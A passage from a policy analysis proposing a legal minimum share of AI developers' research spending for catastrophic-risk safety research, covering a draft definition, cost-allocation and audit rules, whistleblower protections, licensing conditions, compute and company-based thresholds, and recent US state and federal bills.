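A better test holds the model fixed and compares it with and without the new safety method. Safety methods can have an effect separate from general capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed at safety made agents less vulnerable than gains in general capability would predict. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will make such comparisons voluntarily, but a regulation could require large projects to provide them as evidence. The comparisons should not be a condition of qualifying as safety research, because failed experiments are research too and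 some fields have no established benchmark.

### A draft definition and six hard cases

The following draft could replace paragraph (c) of the sample statute in the previous section. It keeps section 41's experimentation test, drops the business component test, and applies the *Union Carbide* rule to mixed projects.

> (c)(1) "Qualifying research" means work by people or AI systems that
>
> (A) tests one or more ways of resolving a technical uncertainty about how to prevent, detect or limit catastrophic risk from AI systems;
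>
> (B) has this as its primary purpose, according to records the developer made before the work began; and
>
> (C) falls within a category the Under Secretary lists by regulation.
>
> (2) Running or maintaining a product's safeguards, routine testing and standard security measures do not qualify.
>
> (3) A developer may treat a separable part of a larger project as its own project, but may count only the costs it would not have incurred without that part.

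Most research on bias and privacy would not count as safety research under this draft, although ARI's list includes both. A legislature with broader aims could change the "catastrophic risk" wording.

Training from human feedback is a good first test of the draft definition. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that they would rate highly. Safety researchers helped to develop the method, but it is now a standard step in making a chatbot, and MT-Bench's high correlation with capability suggests that pleasing users is mostly a matter of capability. The draft excludes ordinary feedback training for a commercial model but covers experiments on where the method fails, for instance when raters cannot tell whether an answer is right.

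Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, is an easier case and belongs on the list. A project to detect deception would qualify even if engineers later used the findings to make the model faster, but a project started to cut running costs would not. Correlations can't be used to classify interpretability work, because Ren and colleagues left the field out for lack of well-established benchmarks.

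Product content filters mostly do not qualify as safety research under paragraph (2). Developer A could separate out its $120m of experiments on weapons requests, which would bring it to 4.6% rather than 7%.

Research on securing model weights is harder to classify. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Guards, access controls and standard encryption do not count as safety research. The Frascati Manual makes a similar distinction for software, counting work on new security techniques as R&D but not the use of standard ones. Even work on new techniques may fail the purpose test, because the developer also wants to protect a valuable asset. If legislators want this work to count, the statute should presume that its purpose is safety.

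Pre-release testing that the law already requires is harder to classify. The section 41 regulation lets a carmaker claim for a redesign made to meet government fuel-economy rules. Frascati excludes routine compliance but allows statisticians to count the first three phases of clinical trials, which come before permission to manufacture. Work can therefore count as research even when the law requires it. Under the draft, inventing a better test qualifies, but running an established set of tests on a new model is routine and does not. Suppose Developer A's mandatory tests cost $300m, which is already included in the base. Counting them would raise its share from 4% to 5.5%, and every new testing duty would reduce the amount of other research needed to meet the floor. Studies that the agency itself orders, as under the pesticide law, should still count.

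Grants to outside researchers count if the work they fund qualifies. Section 41 generally counts only 65% of what a company pays contractors for research, but a spending floor could count grants in full, since an independent university has less reason to relabel other work as safety research. The recipient should not be an affiliate of the developer or be required to spend the money on the developer's services. Like any new spending, grants also increase the base, so an additional $400m would bring Developer A to $1.2bn out of $20.4bn, or 5.9%.

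### Money, staff or computing power

Money is the most practical base because it covers salaries, chips and grants, and companies already keep accounts. The statute still needs rules on timing and prices. If Developer A buys $6bn of chips that last four years, the base should rise by $1.5bn a year rather than by $6bn at once. If its safety team uses computing time that costs $100m to provide, but the company books it at a list price of $400m, the extra $300m adds about 1.5 percentage points to its safety share without any extra research. The law should therefore require the company to book computing time at cost.

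Computing power is closer than money to what safety teams run short of, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly did. But a minimum measured only in computing power would give no credit for theoretical work that needs people and very little hardware. Chips also vary in speed, so a law that counted chip-hours would let a developer comply by giving its safety team its oldest machines. Congress could set the main minimum in money and add a smaller one for computing power, so that a company could not comply by funding salaries and grants while refusing its researchers chips.

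Staff is the simplest base to count, but headcount becomes a poor measure of safety work once AI agents do much of the research. Suppose Developer A has 2,000 researchers, including 200 who work on safety, and so exactly meets a 10% staff floor. If it then replaces 1,000 of its capability researchers with agents, its safety share doubles to 20%, even if it does more capability research than before. If it had instead replaced half of its safety team with agents, its share would have fallen to 5.3%, even if the agents had doubled the team's output.

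This is already a practical problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Later that year, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* described AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development. Its authors, Fist, Khan and colleagues, see empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much it will speed up AI development. They also note that companies keep much of the best information on automation to themselves. A regulator would therefore struggle to adjust a headcount for the work that agents do.

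The definition of research needs updating as well. The OECD's Frascati Manual treats human input as inherent to creativity and requires a researcher's contribution to every project. A developer could therefore argue that fully automated projects are not research and leave them out of the base. To prevent this, the draft covers work "by people or by AI systems", and the definition of the base needs the same words.

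Agents do their research through inference, the computation a trained model uses to produce output. A base that covered only training would exclude inference. Reading or writing one token takes roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) for each parameter in use. If Developer A's safety agents process five trillion tokens a year on a model that uses one trillion parameters, they perform 2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12, or about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold for a training run.

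The harder task is to separate this work from other inference, because the same chips may serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. The law could require developers to assign a project code to every research job before it starts. Their systems could then add up chip time by code, adjusting for chip speed. Tax law already accepts a similar method, as the section 41 regulation lists processing time as one reasonable way to divide the use of mixed-purpose software. If the base is measured in money, the developer would multiply the chip time by its cost.

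Metering doesn't show whether the work was worth doing. Developer A could leave a thousand agents repeating nearly identical experiments overnight, all under a valid safety code. Repetition that resolves no uncertainty doesn't qualify under paragraph (1)(A), but an auditor would have to read samples of the agents' work to notice it.

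## Reporting, auditing and proving a breach

Developer A spends 4% of its research budget on qualifying research, but at first the regulator sees only the percentage the company reports, which could be much higher if the company chooses its own accounting methods. To find the true figure, the regulator needs a prescribed accounting method, a signed return, an outside audit, and the power to inspect if the return and the audit differ.

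### Rules for allocating costs

Developer A has reason to record other costs as safety spending, much as telephone companies had reason to shift costs from their other businesses onto their regulated services. From the late 1980s, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made large telephone companies separate the two sets of costs. Each company filed a manual explaining its method, and an outside auditor checked that the company followed it. The company had to assign a cost directly to one side where it could, divide a shared cost according to what caused it, and use a general ratio only when neither was possible. The FCC has since released the largest companies from most of these rules.

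Four accounting choices would raise the share that Developer A reports:

| What Developer A does | Share it reports | Rule that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Lets an affiliate overcharge the safety team for computing time | 5.5% | One price for every team, no higher than the affiliate's cost |
| Divides a shared computing cluster by headcount | 4.9% | Divide by metered chip time |
| Moves $8bn of other research to a foreign subsidiary | 6.7% | Count the whole corporate group |
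| Pays a $1.2bn grant on 30 December | 9.4% | Count spending when the work happens |

The rule that developers must book computing time at cost is easier to evade if the data centres belong to an affiliate, a company under the same control. Developer A's affiliate can overcharge the safety team by $300m and give the product teams a matching discount, so that the base stays the same and the group pays nothing extra. Developer A has a genuine invoice for the higher price, so the rule has to cover the affiliate's own cost records. The FCC generally capped the price of services bought from an affiliate at the affiliate's cost or the market value, whichever was lower.

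Shared infrastructure makes safety spending hard to measure even without an affiliate. Suppose Developer A runs a cluster that costs $3bn a year, and its safety staff are 10% of its researchers but use 4% of the chip time. Allocating the cost by headcount attributes $300m to safety research, while allocating it by chip time attributes $120m. The meter should record the time that teams use rather than the time they reserve. Otherwise, the company could reserve chips for the safety team, leave them idle and still count their cost as safety spending.

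Moving $8bn of capability research abroad cuts the base to $12bn. The statute can prevent this by applying the percentage to the whole corporate group and ignoring payments between its companies. Section 41 of the tax code already treats companies under common control as one taxpayer. Foreign records are harder to obtain. American audit regulators could not fully inspect accounting firms in China until 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges. The statute could therefore count foreign safety research toward the floor only if the developer makes the records available in the United States.

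The December grant works because the company counts the money when it pays. If the recipient will spend the $1.2bn evenly over the next three years, Developer A should count nothing this year and $400m in each of those years. Rushing to spend money may also mean it is spent less well. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that US federal agencies spent almost five times as much on procurement in the last week of the financial year as in an average week, and that their year-end IT projects were of lower quality. Letting a developer make up a small shortfall the following year would reduce the rush.

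Overcharging, headcount and the foreign subsidiary together would let Developer A report $1.28bn of qualifying research on a base of $12bn. That is 10.7%, so the company would appear to comply without doing any new research.

### The annual return

The return should break down the base by group company and by quarter, and list every qualifying project with its cost, its chip time and the date the developer recorded its purpose. It should also reconcile the total with the group's audited accounts and its tax return. A company that wants a small research total for the floor usually wants a large one for the research tax credit, so unexplained differences are a good place for auditors to start.

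A named officer should sign the developer's report. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their accounts, and knowingly signing a false certificate is a crime. Developer A's finance chief can vouch for the totals but probably not for the purpose of an interpretability project, so the head of safety research should sign for the project list.

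### What the new audit laws cover

According to CSIS, legislators dropped mandatory outside audits from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before either became law. Illinois kept the requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which applies it to frontier developers with more than $500m in annual revenue.

California instead regulated the auditors in September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a law requiring anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register. The companion law, described in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, but expressly allows developers not to hire one.

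| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the law's safety-framework and publication duties, and internal controls | The risks that an AI system poses | Controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer may pay, at market rates | The developer may pay a reasonable fee |
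| Date in the statute | Audits from January 2028 | Criteria for auditors by January 2028 | Registration from January 2029 |

Governor Gavin Newsom has since brought forward the work on both California laws, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

None of these auditors has to check how much a developer spends on safety research. Legislators could add this to the Illinois audit by putting a duty to spend 10% in section 10, because the auditor checks compliance with that whole section. But the auditor could then report a breach that nobody could penalize, because the penalties in section 25 apply only to listed failures, and spending too little is not one of them. Breaking the company's own safety framework is a listed failure, so the legislature could make underspending punishable by requiring every framework to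 contain a commitment to spend at least 10%.

Two other parts of the Illinois law would need changing. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", and a company that spent 9.6% could reasonably claim that it had. If the law required a spending share, the auditor should instead give an opinion on the base and on the amount of qualifying research. The state also receives the report with trade secrets removed, and a developer may well call its research budget a trade secret. The law should require the developer to leave the totals in the state's copy.

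California's AB 1405 covers controls "implemented for an AI system or model". A ledger of research spending may not fit that definition, which would need to mention spending. The law makes it easy to use accountants, because licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically meet most of its rules on reports and independence. Accountants can check the price of a chip-hour, but a spending audit would also need people with the expertise to judge whether an experiment addresses catastrophic risk.

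According to testimony reported by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature, arguing that AI auditing lacks objective standards. This objection matters little for auditing spending totals, which accountants know how to check, but considerably for auditing the purpose of each project. An agency could narrow the problem by publishing its rulings on past projects.

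### Who chooses the auditor

All three laws let the developer choose its auditor but try to protect the auditor's independence in other ways. In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. AB 1405 stops auditors from reviewing their own work and from negotiating for a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier version also banned them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the final text omits this ban. An auditor could therefore approve Developer A's return and join the company the following week.

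Under these rules, auditors still have an interest in being hired again. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", Jefferson Public Radio reported. In November 2026, a panel convened by Newsom recommended that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

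Good evidence for this remedy comes from another industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made all these changes together, the experiment does not show how much assignment alone would achieve.

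A state could copy most of this. Illinois already charges large frontier developers a proportional share of the cost of running its law, and a similar levy could pay the auditors. Finding enough auditors may be harder. Gujarat had many, but few people understand frontier safety research, and many of those who do have worked for the companies they would audit. The state would also need competent staff of its own. California's responsible agency estimated that an earlier version of the registry, which did not assign auditors to developers, would cost $5m to $10m a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The FRONTIER Act would instead license verifiers, so the government could withdraw a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable.

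### Inspection and trade secrets

An auditor sees only what Developer A provides, so the agency needs its own power to demand records. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, limits how the agency can use this power. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a city ordinance that made it a crime for hotel keepers to refuse to show police their guest registers on demand. The Court objected that hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment.

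A statute can easily fix this. It can require the agency to send a written demand, give the developer perhaps ten days to challenge it before a judge, and make the developer preserve the records in the meantime. The Court applies a more lenient rule to inspections of "closely regulated" industries, but in *Patel* it counted only four: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. A drafter should not assume that the Court will add AI. Inspectors will usually need a warrant to enter a data centre without consent. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety inspections, they can get one without suspecting a breach if they show that they chose the site under a neutral plan, such as a rota.

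Once the agency has the records, it must decide what it can publish. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned research data that pesticide makers had given to the EPA. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation for disclosing them. The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing those submitted in that period could be a taking of property. From 1978, the statute specified which data the agency could disclose. Monsanto submitted data on those terms in return for permission to sell its products, so disclosure under them was not a taking.

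A floor should therefore specify from the start what the agency will publish. The base, total spending on qualifying research and the resulting percentage would be enough for the public, while the project list could stay confidential. Even advance notice may not fully protect the government. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court distinguished *Monsanto*, reasoning that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government grants. A developer that needs no permit to sell AI services could make the same argument, though it would have less to object to if the agency published only these figures.

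### Employees as a source of proof

Records do not always show why a company ran a project. An employee could tell a regulator that Developer A had backdated its purpose records, much as insiders exposed OpenAI's handling of its 20% pledge.

The Illinois law protects employees who report a violation of the Act to the state, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But its protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The people most likely to notice a false return, who work in finance or schedule jobs on the computing cluster, would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A law that sets a funding floor should protect anyone who handles the relevant records, including contractors and former employees. AB 1405 adds a useful protection for the auditor's staff,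 who may know that their firm overlooked something to keep a client.

Rewarding whistleblowers would bring in more reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1m.

### From discrepancy to finding

The agency should send Developer A a draft finding that gives the evidence for each correction. It uses the group's accounts to add $8bn back to the base. It uses the affiliate's cost records to remove $300m from qualifying research, and the cluster's usage logs to remove another $180m. Qualifying research is then $0.8bn out of a base of $20bn, or 4%. After the company has had time to reply, the agency issues a final finding with reasons that a court can review.

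The statute should also specify who has to prove what. The agency can reasonably be expected to prove the size of the base. The developer holds the records, so it should have to prove that its projects qualify, as companies do when they claim the research tax credit. If the agency had to prove that each project did not qualify, a developer would benefit from keeping bad records.

Developers will win some disputes about purpose, so the finding should state a separate value for each rejected project. If a court later decides that $200m of rejected work was safety research, the shortfall drops from $1.2bn to $1bn and the rest of the finding can stand.

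## Making the floor a condition of a licence

Once the agency has found that Developer A spent $1.2bn too little on qualifying research, it needs a way to make the company close the gap. Under a licensing law, no developer may train or release a frontier model without a licence, and every licence requires its holder to meet the floor. If a company falls short, the agency can refuse it permission to start its next model.

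No American developer needs such a licence today. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) instructs officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing, so officials cannot use it to require licences, but Congress could still give them that power.

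### How a licence would carry the floor

Nuclear power is the best-known American model. The Atomic Energy Act makes it illegal to run a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and applicants must show that they are technically and financially qualified. A licence lasts up to 40 years and comes with conditions. One is that the owner must show it will be able to pay for dismantling the plant. The NRC sets the minimum amount by formula, and the owner reports on the fund at least every two years.

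A research floor needs a shorter cycle, because a developer's budget can double in a year. A first-time applicant would submit a research plan. After that, the annual return could double as the renewal application:

> (a) A covered developer may not train or release a frontier model without a licence from the Under Secretary.
>
> (b) Each licence shall require its holder to spend at least the required percentage of its AI-related development expenditures on qualifying research each fiscal year.
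>
> (c) A licence lasts one year. The Under Secretary shall renew it if the annual return shows compliance or the holder undertakes to make up the shortfall in the following year.
>
> (d) If the holder does neither, or breaks its undertaking, the Under Secretary may suspend its permission to start new training runs and release new models.

Annual renewal would make the developer show that it had complied, whereas under a 40-year licence the agency would have to open a case every time a developer fell short. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, gives the developer some protection. If it applies for renewal on time, its old licence stays in force until the agency decides, so officials cannot shut a developer down by delaying a decision. Before suspending a licence, the agency must usually give written notice and a chance to comply, unless the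 breach was wilful or public safety requires faster action.

Developer A would therefore probably get a second chance. If its base stayed at $20bn, it would owe $3.2bn of qualifying research the next year, made up of the usual $2bn and the missing $1.2bn. If it fell short again, a suspension under paragraph (d) would stop new models but leave existing ones running, because switching those off would mostly hurt customers.

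A reactor owner can contest a suspension at a hearing within the NRC and then has 60 days to take the case to a federal appeals court. An AI developer could have the same route. If Developer A appeals only over $200m of rejected projects, the statute should require it to start making up the other $1bn of its shortfall while the court decides.

### Conditions must serve the licensing law

An agency can use a licence only for the purposes Congress gave it. In *New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1969), the state wanted the NRC's predecessor to consider the hot water that a planned reactor would release into the Connecticut River. A federal appeals court held that Congress had given the commission power over radiation hazards but not over heat discharged into rivers. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976). It held that the energy regulator's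 duty to serve the "public interest" did not let it ban job discrimination throughout the industry, because the phrase took its meaning from the purposes of the energy statutes.

If the only stated purpose of an AI licensing law is to prevent dangerous releases, a developer could object that research on models not yet built does not serve that purpose. The drafter can answer this objection in advance by stating the purpose as "to reduce catastrophic risk from present and future frontier models". A condition that made developers pay to retrain displaced workers would still fall outside this purpose. The floor should also appear in the statute itself, as in paragraph (b), because a general power to impose "appropriate conditions" would be open to the *West Virginia* objection.

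Many of Canada's mobile spectrum licences require the holder to spend at least 2% of its adjusted revenue from that spectrum on telecommunications research and development. The licences use the definition of research from income tax law and exempt small operators. The condition fits its legal basis well, because Canadian telecommunications law lists stimulating research among its objectives, and the minister may consider those objectives when issuing licences. But operators only have to average 2% over the licence term. Under a similar rule, a frontier AI developer with a ten-year licence could put off most of its safety research until the end.

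### The compute thresholds

A licensing law has to say when a developer needs a licence, and most laws and bills on frontier AI start with training compute. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the threshold in California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a transparency report and report safety incidents, and those with more than $500m in annual revenue have further duties. The EU AI Act's compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's.

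| Law or bill | Threshold | What a developer must do above it | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, and assess and reduce systemic risks unless it rebuts the presumption that the model poses them | The Commission |
| California SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 | Publish and report | The legislature |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | Submit to federal testing | Congress, on a proposal from the energy secretary |
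| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | 10^25 | Obtain permission | The head of a new department, every year |

Neither of the two laws in force requires permission to train or release a model.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of models above the threshold would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy such a model without meeting both duties, and the penalty for a violation would be at least $1m a day. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including licensing requirements.

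The bill is not quite a licensing law. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* refers to "pre-market approvals", but the bill does not require a model to pass its tests, so a developer that cooperates fully can still release a model that gets a terrible report. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the department would get no formal regulatory power or new money, but considers the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly grow into active regulation.

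Section 4(a) lists the developer's duties, and section 4(b) bans deployment by anyone who is not meeting them. Congress could add a floor with one more paragraph in section 4(a) requiring developers to spend a set percentage on qualifying research, and the deployment ban would then enforce it automatically. However, the ban covers only access outside the developer's custody, so a company that missed the floor could still train models and use them internally. The testing programme would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so the drafter should specify whether the floor ends with it.

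A minimum fine of $1m a day would cost Developer A $365m a year, which is 0.9% of its revenue and less than a third of its shortfall. The company would save $835m by paying the fine instead of making up the shortfall, although a court could impose a larger fine. According to Biometric Update, $1m a day would hurt even the largest companies. Being unable to release a new model would still be a much stronger reason to comply.

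### A bill that does require permission

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would require a licence for advanced AI models. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need government authorization to develop or distribute these models and approval for each one before deployment, and could lose their authorization for breaking the rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. After the November elections, Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described it as gaining support, but doubted whether moderate Democrats would back it.

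This bill's pause on development would block some of the research that a floor is meant to fund. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems until the new department has staff and rules. Much safety research consists of fine-tuning a model to see how its behaviour changes. If Congress wanted both the pause and the floor, it would need to exempt such experiments or start the floor later.

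### Why compute is a poor trigger for the floor

Training compute has advantages as the threshold in a licensing law. A developer knows before starting a training run whether it will cross the threshold, and an inspector can check the figure against chip records. Compute also correlates with what a model can do. But a compute threshold applies to a single model, while the floor is a yearly duty on a company.

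Suppose Developer A trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP this year and a better one with 6 × 10^25 FLOP next year. If it needs a licence only for runs above 10^26 FLOP, it won't need one next year, and the floor will no longer apply to it even though its research budget is still $20bn.

Training compute sometimes falls from one model generation to the next. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI probably used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. OpenAI seems to have trained a smaller model and put more of its effort into the later stages of training. To keep the duty from lapsing, a statute could cover any company that "has trained" a model above the threshold, as SB 53 does. But a company that crossed the threshold once and then gave up frontier research would remain covered.

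Developers could also stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act addresses this by adding the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to that of the original run. The EU AI Act counts all of this plus the computation used to generate artificial training data. Neither counts the computing time that a company's AI agents use for research, which may be a large part of the base.

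The threshold can also become outdated, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its Advanced AI Framework that dangerous models may come to need fewer FLOP. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its 10^26 figure but not lower it, so they could not extend it to cover such models. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a new definition takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. This guards against an agency extending its own reach, but approval could take years.

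### Triggers based on the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that frontier AI law should apply to companies based on features such as their annual spending on AI research. Many of the risks come from how a company operates, such as how it protects its model weights and uses unreleased models internally. The amount of compute used for any one model is a poor guide to either.

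This argument is even stronger for a research floor, because an agency that has to measure Developer A's research spending to calculate the floor can use the same figure to decide whether the company needs a licence.

Anthropic combines the two approaches by adding a compute test, 10^25 FLOP, to its thresholds of $500m in AI revenue or $1bn in AI research spending. The results differ most for unusual companies:

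| Company (invented) | A training run above 10^26 this year | More than $1bn of AI research | Anthropic's combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, latest run 6 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up with no revenue, $1.5bn of research, run of 3 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Small lab with $100m of revenue, $300m of research, run of 1.2 × 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
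| Carmaker with $2bn of driverless-car research, largest run 10^24 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

The carmaker example shows why a spending test needs a compute test beside it. The main drawback of Anthropic's approach is that the small lab may have a dangerous model and no duties at all. This matters little for the floor, because 10% of the lab's research budget is only $30m, but it matters a great deal for safety testing. A legislature could therefore apply the floor to large companies and testing duties to any model above a compute threshold.

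The FRONTIER Act measures revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and includes affiliates, so a company does not fall outside the law because of one year of low revenue or spending, or because it creates a new subsidiary. The Act applies this test on the first day of every month. A yearly floor should instead fix a company's status at the start of its financial year. Otherwise, a developer that became covered in November could owe a percentage of its spending going back to January.

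### California's initiative 25-0034

The most detailed American design for certifying AI developers came from a private citizen, Alexander Oldham. He filed the first version in December 2025 as a California ballot initiative, a proposed law that goes to the voters if it gets enough signatures. According to Ballotpedia (2025), that version would have let a new commission license AI companies and deny them permission to expand. The amended text, *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), relies mainly on delay.

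It would cover companies that do substantial frontier research in California, have a system above a capability threshold, and meet at least two of six size criteria, such as spending $500m a year on AI research or employing more than 500 AI staff. Each company would write a plan for preventing or compensating five kinds of harm, including safety risks and job losses. The commission would issue one-year certificates to companies whose plans matched "Demonstrated Best Practices", measures that at least one frontier company had already carried out and that others of similar size could afford.

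A certified company could train or release a more powerful system 14 days after notifying the commission, while an uncertified one would have to wait 45 days. The commission could then delay the uncertified company by up to 180 more days. It would first have to find in writing that the company's plan was materially inadequate, that a certified rival had shown that something better was feasible, that the deficiency created a material risk, and that delay was necessary to stop the company from getting ahead of safer competitors. The company could end the delay early by fixing the problem. If the commission missed a deadline, the law would treat the training or release as approved.

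The text contains no research floor, but the best-practice rule could create one. If a rival of similar size spends 10% of its research budget on safety and Developer A spends 4%, the commission could refuse to certify Developer A and delay its next model. If the company expects that model to earn $5bn a year, a 180-day delay would cost it about $2.5bn in sales, twice its shortfall in safety spending. The fine for breaking a certification condition would be a weaker penalty. It is capped at 15% of California revenue during the violation, or $750m for a year-long violation if the company earns $5bn a year in California.

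This design can only raise companies to the level of the best performer. If every developer spent 4%, nobody would have shown that 10% was feasible, so the commission could not delay anyone. The text also expressly forbids it to delay the whole industry. Developers would have a reason not to set an example that the commission might later make a standard.

Two other clauses would make it harder to require a fixed percentage. One would let companies reduce harm by "any effective method", so Developer A could offer stronger safeguards instead of research. The other would require every obligation to have an "essential nexus" to harm caused by the company's own systems and to be roughly proportional to that harm. These tests, which Oldham took from Supreme Court cases on building permits, would make it hard to justify requiring research into the risks of future models. A drafter reusing the design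 should make the floor a separate condition of certification.

The initiative also shows how quickly capability thresholds become outdated. Until the commission wrote its own rules, one trigger was an improvement of at least 20% on any of four named benchmarks. Before Oldham filed, the leading models had already scored above 84% on all four, which left no room for a 20% improvement because the maximum score is 100%.

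The measure never went to a vote. The California Secretary of State cleared it for circulation on 4 February 2026, with 546,651 signatures due by 3 August. Collecting them would have cost about $8.2m at Ballotpedia's 2024 average of $15.08 per signature. Hackeling (2026), in *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection*, notified county officials on 26 February that Oldham had withdrawn the measure. The notice gives no reason.

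### Delay, incumbents and political misuse

Licensing can be slow. The NRC took almost four years to license the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and AI developers release new models every few months. But most of the time spent on a nuclear application goes to judging whether a design is safe. To enforce a floor, the agency would only have to compare a company's spending with a percentage once a year, without examining individual models. Automatic approval after a deadline, as in the initiative, would also help, although an understaffed agency would then approve a lot by default. For the floor, the statute could let a licence continue if the agency missed its deadline, while the company still owed any shortfall. The agency would still have to pay its staff. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) put the cost of the initiative at tens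 of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees and penalties on the companies.

A licence may also protect the companies that already have one. Large developers can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions in revenue, and they may influence the rules. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has repeatedly warned that the largest companies' agendas could shape federal AI policy, according to Biometric Update. A $1bn spending threshold exempts the smallest rivals from the system, but the amount owed jumps once a company crosses it. At 10%, a company that spends $999m owes nothing, while one that spends $1.2bn owes $120m. If the percentage applied only to spending above $1bn, the second company would owe $20m and Developer A would still owe $1.9bn.

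Political misuse is harder to rule out. A government that can withhold a licence can use that power to punish a company it dislikes. The present administration has already fought with one developer, Anthropic, which sued the Pentagon in March 2026 after being labelled a national security threat, according to the Miami Herald. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and the company disabled them for all customers. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the suspension lasted nearly three weeks.

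That order rested on export controls, so the government can already halt a model without a licensing law. A well-drafted licence might give officials less discretion than they have now. Anthropic's framework suggests letting the agency act only on listed violations, requiring it to sue instead of imposing remedies itself, and holding equally capable models to the same standard. Under the initiative, four state authorities would share the appointment of the seven commissioners, who could be removed only for cause. Congress would have difficulty copying this removal rule, because the Supreme Court has spent years narrowing Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal by the president.

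Too many safeguards would make the floor unenforceable. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's later draft bill would let a judge halt a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1bn in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A missing research budget could not meet that test. To allow licences to be suspended over a funding shortfall, Congress would have to name the shortfall as a separate ground. Developers would then probably challenge the suspension as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication.

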